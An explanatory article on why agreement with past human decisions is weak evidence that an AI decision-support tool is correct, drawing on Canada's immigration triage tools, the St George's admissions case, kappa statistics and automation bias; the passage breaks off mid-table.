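# Validating AI decision-support tools beyond agreement with past human decisions

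## What agreement with past decisions measures, and why it is used

A decision-support tool is software that recommends a decision on a case, or on part of one, to the person formally responsible for it. Judges use such tools when they set bail, doctors when they read scans, universities when they sort applications, and immigration officers when they work through visa files. Before an organisation relies on a tool, it has to validate it, which means gathering evidence about whether the recommendations are good enough for the job. A common way to do this is to run the tool on old cases and count how often it gives the answer that people gave at the time. This count is easy to get, but it measures agreement with past decisions, which is evidence that the tool is correct only to the extent that those decisions were right.

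### From sorting files to recommending answers

The simplest tools sort files using rules that people write, such as "if a document is missing, send the file to an officer". More elaborate sorters use rules that a statistical model derives from patterns in thousands of past files. Other tools use a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. It receives a prompt, a text containing the instructions and the case file, and produces a written recommendation, often with reasons.

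Tools built the same way can differ in how much of the decision they take over. McEvenue and Mann (2021) describe this as a spectrum in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. (McEvenue was a director at Canada's immigration department and Mann a government lawyer.) At one end, software sorts files by complexity and shows the officer only the complexity level. Further along, the officer also gets a synopsis of the file, and then a recommendation. Beyond that, the software makes the decision and a person reviews it. At the far end, the decision takes effect without a person reviewing it first.

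The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes tools that only help an officer who makes the final decision. Federal departments must therefore meet the directive's requirements for these tools too, including testing for unintended bias before launch.

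### Four things that are easy to confuse

A small public office, invented here as an example, makes emergency loans. All its numbers are illustrative. Its written rules require that the applicant live in the district, have a household income below a set limit, document an urgent expense from the past 30 days, and owe nothing on an earlier loan. An officer reads the file, applies the rules, and approves or refuses the loan. Some borrowers later repay and others don't. The office now wants a language model to recommend approval or refusal on each file, and it has 1,000 past files to test the model on.

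For each of those files there are four things to keep apart:

- The recorded decision is the one an officer made at the time, as stored in the files, whether right or wrong.
- The correct decision is the one that the rules require on the facts of the case. The archive has no column for it. Some files are close calls, cases that competent people (or the tool on repeated runs) decide both ways, and for these there may be no single correct decision.
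- The outcome is what happened afterwards, here whether the borrower repaid.
- The recommendation is the tool's output.

Suppose an applicant's employer pays her every two weeks. The officer mistakes her payslip for a weekly one, doubles her income as a result, and refuses her. The record shows a refusal although the correct decision was an approval, and there is no outcome because no loan was made. If the tool misreads the payslip in the same way, its recommendation matches the record and its score goes up.

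If a man meets every rule, gets his loan, then loses his job a month later and never repays, the approval was still correct, because the office's rules set conditions for eligibility and don't include the chance of repayment. A tool that recommended refusing him would have correctly predicted that he wouldn't repay, but its recommendation would have broken the rules.

### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

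The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the tool's recommendation equals the recorded decision. An evaluator who computes it is using the archive as the reference standard, the set of answers against which a tool is scored. Suppose the loan office runs its 1,000 files and gets this:

| | Officer approved | Officer refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends approval | 750 | 50 | 800 |
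| Tool recommends refusal | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The tool and the officers agree on 750 approvals and 150 refusals, so the agreement rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. But the officers approved 80% of applicants, so a program that recommended approval for everyone would still have scored 80%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

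Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each kept its own approval rate but their decisions were unrelated. Here both would approve in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both would refuse in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. This means the tool's agreement is roughly 69% of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). For the program that approves everyone, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

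The same agreement rate can go with very different kappas. Suppose the officers and the tool had each approved 950 of the 1,000 applicants and had disagreed on 100 files, 50 in each direction. Agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is this low because the officers and the tool never refused the same file, which can be seen in the full table. An evaluator should therefore ask for the table rather than rely on either summary number.

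Statisticians disagree about how to interpret kappa, so no value is high enough for every purpose. In this basic form, it also weights wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally, though their effects on the people concerned may be very different. Its most important limit is that it corrects only for chance agreement, so the case of the woman with the misread payslip still counts as a success, as it does in the agreement rate.

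### Why organisations use agreement

An office that has decided cases for years already holds thousands of files with decisions attached, and scoring a tool against them takes little more than computer time. Getting new decisions takes much longer. If an officer needs 20 minutes per file, deciding the loan office's 1,000 files afresh takes more than 330 hours. The supply of records can also influence where an organisation first tries a tool. When Canada's immigration department chose an application type for its first AI pilot, McEvenue and Mann report that it weighed four considerations: "best data", complexity, stakes and need. The department looked for large caseloads with structured, reliable data.

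Outcomes take longer to collect than past decisions, and are often missing. A lender has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays a twelve-month loan, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Another reason is the principle that like cases should get like answers. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a leading case on how courts review officials' decisions, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada called it "antithetical to the rule of law" for the law's meaning to depend on which official decides. Stratas, in *The Canadian Law of Judicial Review*, similarly says that judges should, as far as possible, give similar rulings to people in similar situations. Consistency is also among the stated aims of the Treasury Board Secretariat directive.

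This argument supports agreement testing less firmly than it seems to. The *Vavilov* majority also repeated an older holding that some lack of unanimity must be accepted if decision-makers are to be independent, and they declined to create a stricter standard of review for persistent disagreement inside an agency. More importantly, a tool can match the record without treating like cases alike. Suppose one loan officer accepts a bank statement in place of a payslip and a colleague refuses every such file. A tool that treats all these applicants alike has to disagree with one of the two officers, while a tool that had learned each officer's habits would agree with the record more often but be less consistent. The directive is right to list "accurate" and "consistent" as separate aims.

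Still, agreement is a sensible first check. Where rules leave room for judgement, the practice of experienced officers is evidence of what the rules mean. If a tool departs from that practice in 40% of cases, the tool or the practice is seriously flawed, and the office needs to know before launch.

### Agreement in use at Canada's immigration department

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) decides applications for visas, work permits and permanent residence. Its officers assess eligibility (whether the applicant meets the programme's requirements) and admissibility (matters such as security and criminal record). Some of IRCC's tools handle part of the eligibility assessment.

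McEvenue and Mann (2019) describe how the earliest of these tools was built. Data scientists took more than 180,000 visitor-visa applications that the Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017, and looked for the factors that led to near-unanimous approval. Those patterns became rules, which a senior officer reviewed and approved. The system first sets aside any file with a marker of complexity, such as travel with a minor, and sorts the rest into three bins. It approves eligibility for the simplest files and never refuses anyone. Officers decide all other files as usual. By the time the paper was written, the system had sorted over 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in more than 55,000.

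This goes beyond recommending. An officer still assesses admissibility, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's eligibility approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. But *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), based on interviews with officials, found that the department instructed officers not to revisit eligibility on these files unless relevant information came up during the rest of the review.

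To check the pilot, officers reviewed a random 10% of the cases the system processed each day. McEvenue and Mann report that the officers agreed with the system 99.5% of the time. Nalbandian describes the sample as files whose eligibility the model had approved, and reports 99% agreement up to February 2020, which was also the level the department aimed to maintain. This agreement is better evidence than a match with past decisions because the officers did not know the model had already found these applicants eligible, so its answer could not influence them.

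The tool had approved every file in the sample, and when one side of a comparison gives only one answer, kappa is 0 however good the tool is. The plain reading of the 99.5% figure is that officers would have withheld eligibility from about one in 200 of the applicants whom the tool approved. If that rate held across all 55,000 approvals, it would come to about 275 people. The figure supports McEvenue and Mann's conclusion that the outputs were "remarkably consistent with human decision-making", but it does not show whether the officers were right. On that question, McEvenue and Mann also cite a very low incidence of adverse outcomes among the cases the model processed, though they give no rate.

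The department has continued such checks as it has added tools. In IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), officials told a parliamentary committee that some of the files the system selects for approval go to full human review instead. The department currently says it routinely reviews its tools to make sure that results "are consistent with applications that receive a full human review".

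Not all of these tools learned from past files. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, those for visitor visas, visitor records and spousal applications combine officers' rules with rules from data analysis, while the work-permit tools use officers' rules alone. IRCC still checks the work-permit tools against officers' decisions. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for two of them, the department reports that it monitors whether officers make the same positive eligibility determinations as the tools, and that this ensures the tools have not introduced biases. The comparison can reveal a bias that the tool introduces, but not one that the officers share.

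The department has several checks besides agreement with past decisions. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules. According to IRCC's *Using technology responsibly*, the department also tests every tool before launch, assesses privacy, and looks for unequal effects on different groups. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) bars staff from using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications, so the department uses nothing like the loan office's language model for this work.

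### What else there is to test

Using a tool also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry warned that officers might judge an application less strictly if they knew the tool had already approved its eligibility. IRCC responded by keeping the sorting rules out of the user manual and having staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week. Automation bias also raises any agreement rate calculated from decisions that staff made with the tool's answer in view.

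An organisation that wants to know more than how closely its tool resembles its staff can:

- build a new reference standard from blind decisions, made by people who have seen neither the tool's recommendation nor the recorded decision;
- compare recommendations with outcomes, allowing for the outcomes that past refusals prevented;
- change the wording, order or format of the prompt in ways that should not matter, and see whether the recommendation stays put;
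- alter one relevant fact in a copy of a case, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should;
- measure how well people decide with the tool, and compare that with how well they decide without it.

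## How a tool can match past decisions and still be wrong

In 1979 St George's Hospital Medical School in London tested a computer program for screening applicants. The program's gradings matched the staff's closely enough to pass the test. For years afterwards it marked down women and people with non-European names, because the staff whose choices it imitated had done the same.

### The admissions program at St George's

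Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its assessors, wrote the program to save his colleagues time and remove inconsistencies between them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of about 2,500 applicants a year on the written form alone, and about 70% of those who passed this stage received an offer. Franglen studied how the assessors chose and designed the program to mimic them. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. The administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

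Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describe the same figure as a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Unlike an agreement rate, a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it stays high even if one set is always ten points above the other. On either measure, the standard the program had to meet was the panel's own behaviour.

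The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and that being a woman added three on average. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls how he discovered this in 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked an administrator who was using the program to enter one applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

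Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. The school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or origin.

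The agreement test missed this because the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system, as Lowry and Macpherson put it, and matching that bias helped it pass. A fair program would have matched the panel slightly less well. If the number of interviews was fixed and 60 people unfairly lost theirs, 60 others gained one, so the bias affected 120 of the 2,000 decisions. A program that matched the panel in everything except the bias would still have agreed with it on 94% of interview decisions. That is within the biased program's range, so nobody could have told the two apart by their scores.

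Inspecting the program did not expose the problem either, because the reviewers also trusted past decisions. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and "saw nothing wrong". Later, according to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. A comparison with other schools would not have raised concern either, since about 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School.

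### When the record contains errors

For decisions with only two possible answers, there are two ways for a tool and an officer to agree. Both can be right, or both can be wrong, in which case they have given the same wrong answer. So

agreement = P(both right) + P(both wrong)

where P stands for the probability, or share of cases. The second term is the trouble, because it counts shared errors as successes.

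Suppose 10% of the emergency-loan office's 1,000 recorded decisions are wrong, and the office is choosing between two tools. One reproduces every recorded decision. The other is right 97% of the time, both on files the officers got right and on files they got wrong.

| | Tool that copies the record | Tool that is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and officer both right | 900 | 873 |
| Tool and officer both wrong | 100 | 3 |
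| Only the officer right | 0 | 27 |
| Only the tool right | 0 | 97 |
| Agreement | 100% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% |

An office that picked the tool with the higher agreement rate would pick the one with more than three times as many errors. Using Cohen's kappa instead would lead to the same choice, since the copying tool has a kappa of 1, the maximum.

The 10% is a round number, but errors on that scale do occur. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the company claiming the debt. It concluded that the court should have refused 4% of the claims and reduced the amount in 10%.

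If an office knows how often its records are wrong, it can try to work backwards from agreement to accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out the formula for a slightly different situation, in which fallible people mark an AI system's answers as correct or incorrect:

r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the system's true accuracy and r is the share of its answers that people mark as correct. They accept a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability α. In the loan office, a match with the record counts as a mark of "correct". When the errors are independent, s is 0.9 and α is 0.1, so a tool with 97% accuracy has r = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876. Solving for accuracy gives θ = (r − α) / (s − α), which here is (0.876 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.97.

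The formula also shows that a perfect tool would agree with this record only 90% of the time, because it would differ from the officers wherever they were wrong. A score clearly above 90% would be a bad sign, since a tool can reach it only by repeating some of the officers' errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone caller has finished speaking, puts the accuracy of its own labels at about 97.1% and warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. This limit matters most for tools that score close to it. The dataset's best model scores 86.13%, so label errors are not yet what holds it back.

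Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a tool that learned from the officers' decisions, or that misreads the same confusing payslips, will tend to make the same errors as they do. In the extreme case of the copying tool, the record matches every recommendation, right or wrong. Then s and α are both 1, the formula divides by zero, and agreement carries no information about accuracy.

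Without the assumption, an office can only put limits on the tool's accuracy. In the table from the previous section, the tool and the officers agreed on 90% of files and disagreed on the other 100. If 10% of the recorded decisions are wrong, the officers also made 100 errors. The tool's accuracy is 100% if the disputed files are exactly the ones the officers got wrong. It is 80% if the officers were right on every disputed file, because the tool then made 100 errors of its own and repeated the officers' 100.

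A tool can also disagree with people often and still be at least as good as they are. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic in which an AI system suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The suggestions matched the treating physician's decisions in 56.8% of visits. Experienced physicians then rated both the AI's suggestions and the treating physicians' decisions for every visit with a mismatch and a random sample of the rest. They rated the AI's suggestions optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%.

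That result should be discounted somewhat because the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, the company that makes the system, funded the study and had employees working on the ratings. The agreement rate is also low partly because Zeltzer and colleagues counted a match only when the diagnosis group, medication, tests and referrals all agreed. A looser definition gives a higher figure, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a match. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time and some diagnosis from its list 84.2% of the time.

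Errors in a reference standard can also reverse the ranking of models in ordinary machine learning. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With corrected ImageNet labels, a small image-recognition model overtook a larger one once the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%, so a team that trusted the original labels could have deployed the worse model.

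### When most cases get the same answer

A tool can also score high because the caseload is one-sided. If officers approve 95% of applicants, a program that approves everyone will agree with them 95% of the time, but its kappa will still be 0.

A second tool matches 925 of 950 recorded approvals and 25 of 50 recorded refusals. Its agreement rate is also 95%, but it identifies half of the applicants whom the officers refused, and its kappa is about 0.47. In this example, kappa distinguishes two tools that have the same agreement rate. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which compared human and AI labels on 96 research papers, reports kappa alongside percentage agreement because negative cases far outnumbered positive ones.

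But, as with the Canadian visa check, a kappa near 0 doesn't always mean that a tool is useless. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether 100 edited texts had changed as the researchers intended. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time, but their kappa was 0.00. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of how well-formed the summaries were, although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly every case falls into one category, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, and a few cases can change kappa substantially.

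A kappa of 0 can come from a program whose output doesn't depend on the files, or from two careful people whose cases are nearly all alike. An evaluator can tell these apart by reporting agreement separately for recorded approvals and recorded refusals, and by testing on enough refusals to make the refusal figure informative. With only 50 refusals in 1,000 files, each refusal changes that figure by two percentage points.

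### What an average hides

Most of the loan office's files are easy. The income is far below the limit, the documents are all there, and any officer would decide the same way. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 files are like this and the other 100 are close calls. A tool that matches the record on 891 easy files and 50 close calls has an agreement rate of 94.1%, but it does no better than a coin toss on the close calls, where an officer is most likely to want advice.

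The record of past decisions tends to be least reliable on disputed cases. *TamilEOT* estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate overall, but 99.3% accurate on clips where its two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% accurate on clips where they disagreed.

A high agreement rate can also hide errors that affect a small group. Say 30 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the tool treats their turnover as income and refuses them all. Even if all 30 were eligible and the officers approved them, the tool's agreement rate would fall by only three percentage points. At St George's, the applicants who may have been unfairly denied an interview also made up 3% of the total.

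Averages can hide strengths as well as failures. In the urgent-care study, the raters preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of all visits, but that share ranged from 14.4% to 40.8% by type of symptom. It was highest for urinary complaints, where they preferred the physician's in only 9.2% of visits. A clinic that knew only the overall result might use the system too little for some patients and too much for others.

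The remedy is to break the results down by difficulty, by decision and by the groups of people an error would affect before looking at the total. Small groups then need extra files. If the tool makes no errors on 30 self-employed applicants, its true error rate for them could still be close to 10%.

### When the officers disagree with each other

On a close call, the recorded decision depends partly on which loan officer handled the file. Suppose all officers decide the 900 easy files alike, and each would approve 60 of the 100 close calls, but which 60 varies from officer to officer as if at random. Two officers would then agree on a close call with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and on about 952 of the 1,000 files overall, or 95.2%.

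A tool that matches the officers on the easy files and approves every close call would match the record on 960 files on average. It would agree with the officers more often than they agree with each other, without any skill on the hard cases. The popular comparison "as close to our experts as they are to one another" is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

In this example, 96% is also the highest agreement that a tool can reach on average using only the facts of the case. To do reliably better, it would have to infer who decided each file, perhaps from an officer's wording in the notes. A perfect score would mean that the tool had learned to reproduce differences that depended only on which officer happened to get the file.

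A tool's agreement score can change by several points depending on whose judgments it is compared with. *AlphaDiana* (2026) had two people label the errors in 60 records of AI systems attempting reasoning problems, and compared their labels with a language model's. The people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. The model agreed with one of them 84.5% of the time and with the other 91.5%, so an evaluator who used only one person's labels could have reported a score seven points higher or lower depending on which person they chose.

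Disagreement among experts doesn't explain every low score. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared radiotherapy recommendations in 101 cases. An independent specialist matched the hospital's tumour board about 90% of the time, while ChatGPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, matched it 76% of the time. The fair comparison for ChatGPT-4 is the specialist's 90% rather than 100%, but that still leaves a sizeable gap. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT-4 followed guidelines only 76.7% of the time in the 61 simpler cases where they gave a clear answer.

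Some cases have more than one defensible answer, and a reference standard that allows only one can lead an organisation to choose the wrong tool. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Evaluators usually choose such a grader by how well it agrees with a single human answer per item. Guerdan and colleagues compared this with their own method, which lets people mark every answer they find reasonable. In a test of five commercial models that judged whether comments were toxic, the usual method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

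Agreement rates can mislead when people and models break ties differently. If either answer on a borderline loan file is defensible, an officer may refuse out of caution while a tool leans towards approval. Even though both understand the file equally well, the agreement rate counts the tool's approval as an error. A less capable tool that happens to lean towards refusal would score higher.

### Matching for a reason that will not last

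A tool may also agree with good decisions for a bad reason. If the loan officers routinely attached an extra checklist to a file after deciding to refuse it, a tool could match the archived decisions almost perfectly by recommending refusal whenever it found the checklist. New files have no checklist because nobody has decided them yet, so the tool would recommend approval for nearly everyone.

Splitting the archive into older and newer files would not expose this, because the newer files contain checklists as well. The office would have to remove everything that officers added after opening the case, or test the tool on files that are still undecided. (A tool that can search past cases has an even simpler shortcut, which is to find a similar file and copy its decision.)

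A tool can also learn a reason that is sound at first but later stops being sound. If most applicants work at one warehouse whose payslips are always in order, the company's letterhead is a good guide to whether the officers will approve. If the warehouse then closes and former employees send in old payslips, the officers will notice the dates, but a tool that relies on the letterhead will still recommend approval.

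Tools that learn from outcomes can be wrong in a related way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first by predicting who will develop complications. Some patients avoid complications because staff rightly gave them priority. In the data, they look like patients who never needed it, so the model may rank similar patients low. Because past outcomes depended on the staff's decisions, the model's predictions may no longer hold once it changes those decisions.

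### What consistent experts know

Despite these problems, past decisions can contain knowledge that is missing from outcome data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argued in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that when experts consistently decide a certain type of case the same way, they are probably right. They gave the example of bail in New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If every judge detains such defendants, there is no data on what these defendants would have done if released. Statisticians can often correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the few similar cases whose outcomes they do have, but here there are no such cases, so the judges' unanimity is the best information available.

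The 2021 paper also argues that outcome data can measure the wrong thing even when it is complete. Its main example is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls a social worker should investigate. A model helps them by predicting whether the child will end up in foster care. But the staff want to know whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk need help that doesn't involve leaving home. A model that predicts only foster care can miss these children, while experienced staff may recognise them.

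De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore combine the two sources of information. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the case data.
2. Pick out the cases in which the model predicts one decision with at least 95% probability. Its probabilities must be calibrated, so that experts really do make that decision about 95% of the time when it predicts 95%.
3. Check that the prediction doesn't hinge on one or a few people. Usually only one expert decided each case, and a night-shift worker may see calls that nobody else sees. The method estimates how much the prediction would change if a given expert's decisions counted slightly more, and keeps a case only if the influence is spread across many experts who pull the same way, or is negligible.
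4. Train the final model on the expert decision for the cases that remain, and on the observed outcome for all others.

The argument that this is better on average than using outcomes alone assumes that, within the selected cases, the expert decisions are closer than the outcomes to what the organisation cares about.

The researchers first tested the method in simulations built on emergency-department data. A patient truly needed priority if they were going to be hospitalised, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome covered only hospitalisation. Twenty simulated experts, who judged the patients, were good at recognising need in general but poor at recognising it in younger, pain-free patients who would later be hospitalised. The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random one who doesn't.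 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.796 |
| Expert decisions only | 0.425 to 0.547 |
| Consistent expert decisions, outcomes elsewhere | 0.858 to 0.860 |

The ranges cover five versions of the experts' mistakes. Imitating the experts on every case gave results around chance or worse, while imitating them only where they were consistent gave the best results. This is evidence for using expert decisions selectively rather than treating the whole archive as correct. However, the researchers built the simulated experts to have real knowledge where they were consistent.

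They then gave the experts a bias against women. When half of the experts turned away every woman, the combined method still scored 0.816, compared with 0.795 for outcomes alone. When all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, it scored 0.807, because 80% is below the 95% that the method requires. But when every expert turned away every woman, the method treated their shared bias as expertise, and its score fell to 0.602.

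The real data from Allegheny County covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county used a risk model. One model was trained on foster-care placements and another on the staff's decisions. The model trained on decisions was much better at identifying cases in which a social worker later confirmed the allegation or the family received services, but worse at predicting placement. The combined model did better than the placement model on confirmed allegations and services, and predicted placement about as well.

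This supports the claim that the staff knew something the outcome left out. The support is limited, because the confirmations depend on social workers' own judgements. If social workers share the hotline staff's misconceptions, the extra measure will reflect them too. It also covers only calls that the staff chose to investigate. The potential gain also varies with the setting. In the 2018 experiments on the same county's data, the earlier version of the method made little difference, because there were few calls that staff could be confidently predicted to turn away.

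Agreement between AI systems is not a reliable sign of correctness either. *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of online comments about migration from Nepal, had language models identify the type of person each comment expressed. When labeling comments one at a time, the models agreed with each other more than native speakers did. Yet they scored only 0.47 to 0.50 out of 1 against the human reference, largely because they assigned a type to 116 comments that people judged to express none.

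A tool's disagreement with past decisions deserves most attention where officers are consistent and can point to the rule or fact behind their decision. If a loan applicant lives outside the district and every officer would refuse, a tool that recommends approval is almost certainly wrong. Consistency without such a reason is much weaker evidence that the tool is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the data alone whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a bias. They suggest checking whether adding the expert decisions changes how often the model selects people from different groups. In their simulations, the gap between men and women shifted by 0.59 when every expert turned away every woman, and by 0.10 to 0.21 in the milder cases. A large shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias, because correcting an earlier injustice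 would also change the rates.

The 95% requirement would not necessarily have protected applicants to St George's. A 15-point penalty would not change the outcome for very strong or very weak candidates. Among those in between, a panel that applied it regularly would have rejected nearly everyone with a non-European name and interviewed nearly everyone else with the same grades. These decisions would have been highly consistent, and the method would have treated them as expertise.

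## How automation bias raises agreement once a tool is in use

The scores discussed so far compare a tool's recommendations with decisions that people made without it. Once the tool is in use, officers usually see its recommendation before they decide, and automation bias leads some of them to follow it. An agreement rate from live use therefore reflects both how good the tool is and how readily officers defer to it.

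### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the loan office's tool misreads the pay period on a payslip and recommends refusal, and an officer who would have read the payslip correctly refuses the loan. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. If the tool is also meant to warn of unpaid earlier loans and misses one, an officer who would normally have searched the ledger may see no warning and approve the loan. Both errors raise measured agreement because the officer's decision matches the tool's output.

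Omission errors are harder to guard against. The officer can check a warning by looking at one item, but when there is no warning, they have to repeat the whole search that the tool was meant to save them.

The clearest measurement comes from an eye-tracking study of breast screening, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The 32-point drop is a poor guide to ordinary clinics, because the study had only ten readers and the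 researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors, but the study does show that a missing prompt can change where an expert looks.

Staff may defer to a tool because of their own bias, but an organisation's procedures can also tell them to trust it more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military trainees. An officer who follows such a rule, like the Canadian instruction not to revisit eligibility approvals, will agree with the tool almost every time, and their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

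### What giving way does to agreement and accuracy

Suppose the loan officers, working alone, are right on 90% of files, the tool is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 files, both are right on 765 and both are wrong on 15, so they agree on 780, or 78%. Of the other 220 files, the officer alone is right on 135 and the tool alone is right on 85.

Now the officers see the recommendations, and in 60% of disagreements they adopt the tool's answer, whether the tool is right or wrong. They change their decision on 132 files, so agreement rises to 912 files, or 91.2%. Of those changes, 81 replace a correct decision with a wrong one and 51 do the reverse. The officers therefore make 30 fewer correct decisions, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

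The same behaviour does some good when the tool is better. Suppose only the tool is right on 5.5% of all files, and only the officer is right on 4.5%. They initially agree on the other 90%, and the tool alone is 91% accurate.

| | Tool with 85% accuracy | Tool with 91% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when officers decide alone | 78% | 90% |
| Agreement when they give way in 60% of disagreements | 91.2% | 96% |
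| Officers' accuracy alone | 90% | 90% |
| Officers' accuracy with the tool | 87% | 90.6% |

Two formulas give these results. If *a* is the agreement rate when officers decide alone and *d* is the share of disagreements in which they give way, then

agreement in use = a + d × (1 − a)

accuracy in use = officers' accuracy + d × (tool's accuracy − officers' accuracy)

Any deference to the tool raises agreement, but it raises accuracy only if the tool is better than the officers, and lowers it if the tool is worse. A manager who sees agreement rise from 78% to 91% after launch can't tell from that increase whether decisions are getting better.

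The second formula assumes that officers follow good and bad advice equally often, but real officers may be more or less discerning. Suppose officers using the weaker tool still switch on 132 files, which puts agreement at 91.2% whichever files they are. If those files include all 85 on which the tool was right, the officers' accuracy rises to 93.8%, which is better than either the officers or the tool alone. If the tool was wrong on all 132, their accuracy drops to 76.8%.

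### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effects. In its experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

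| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
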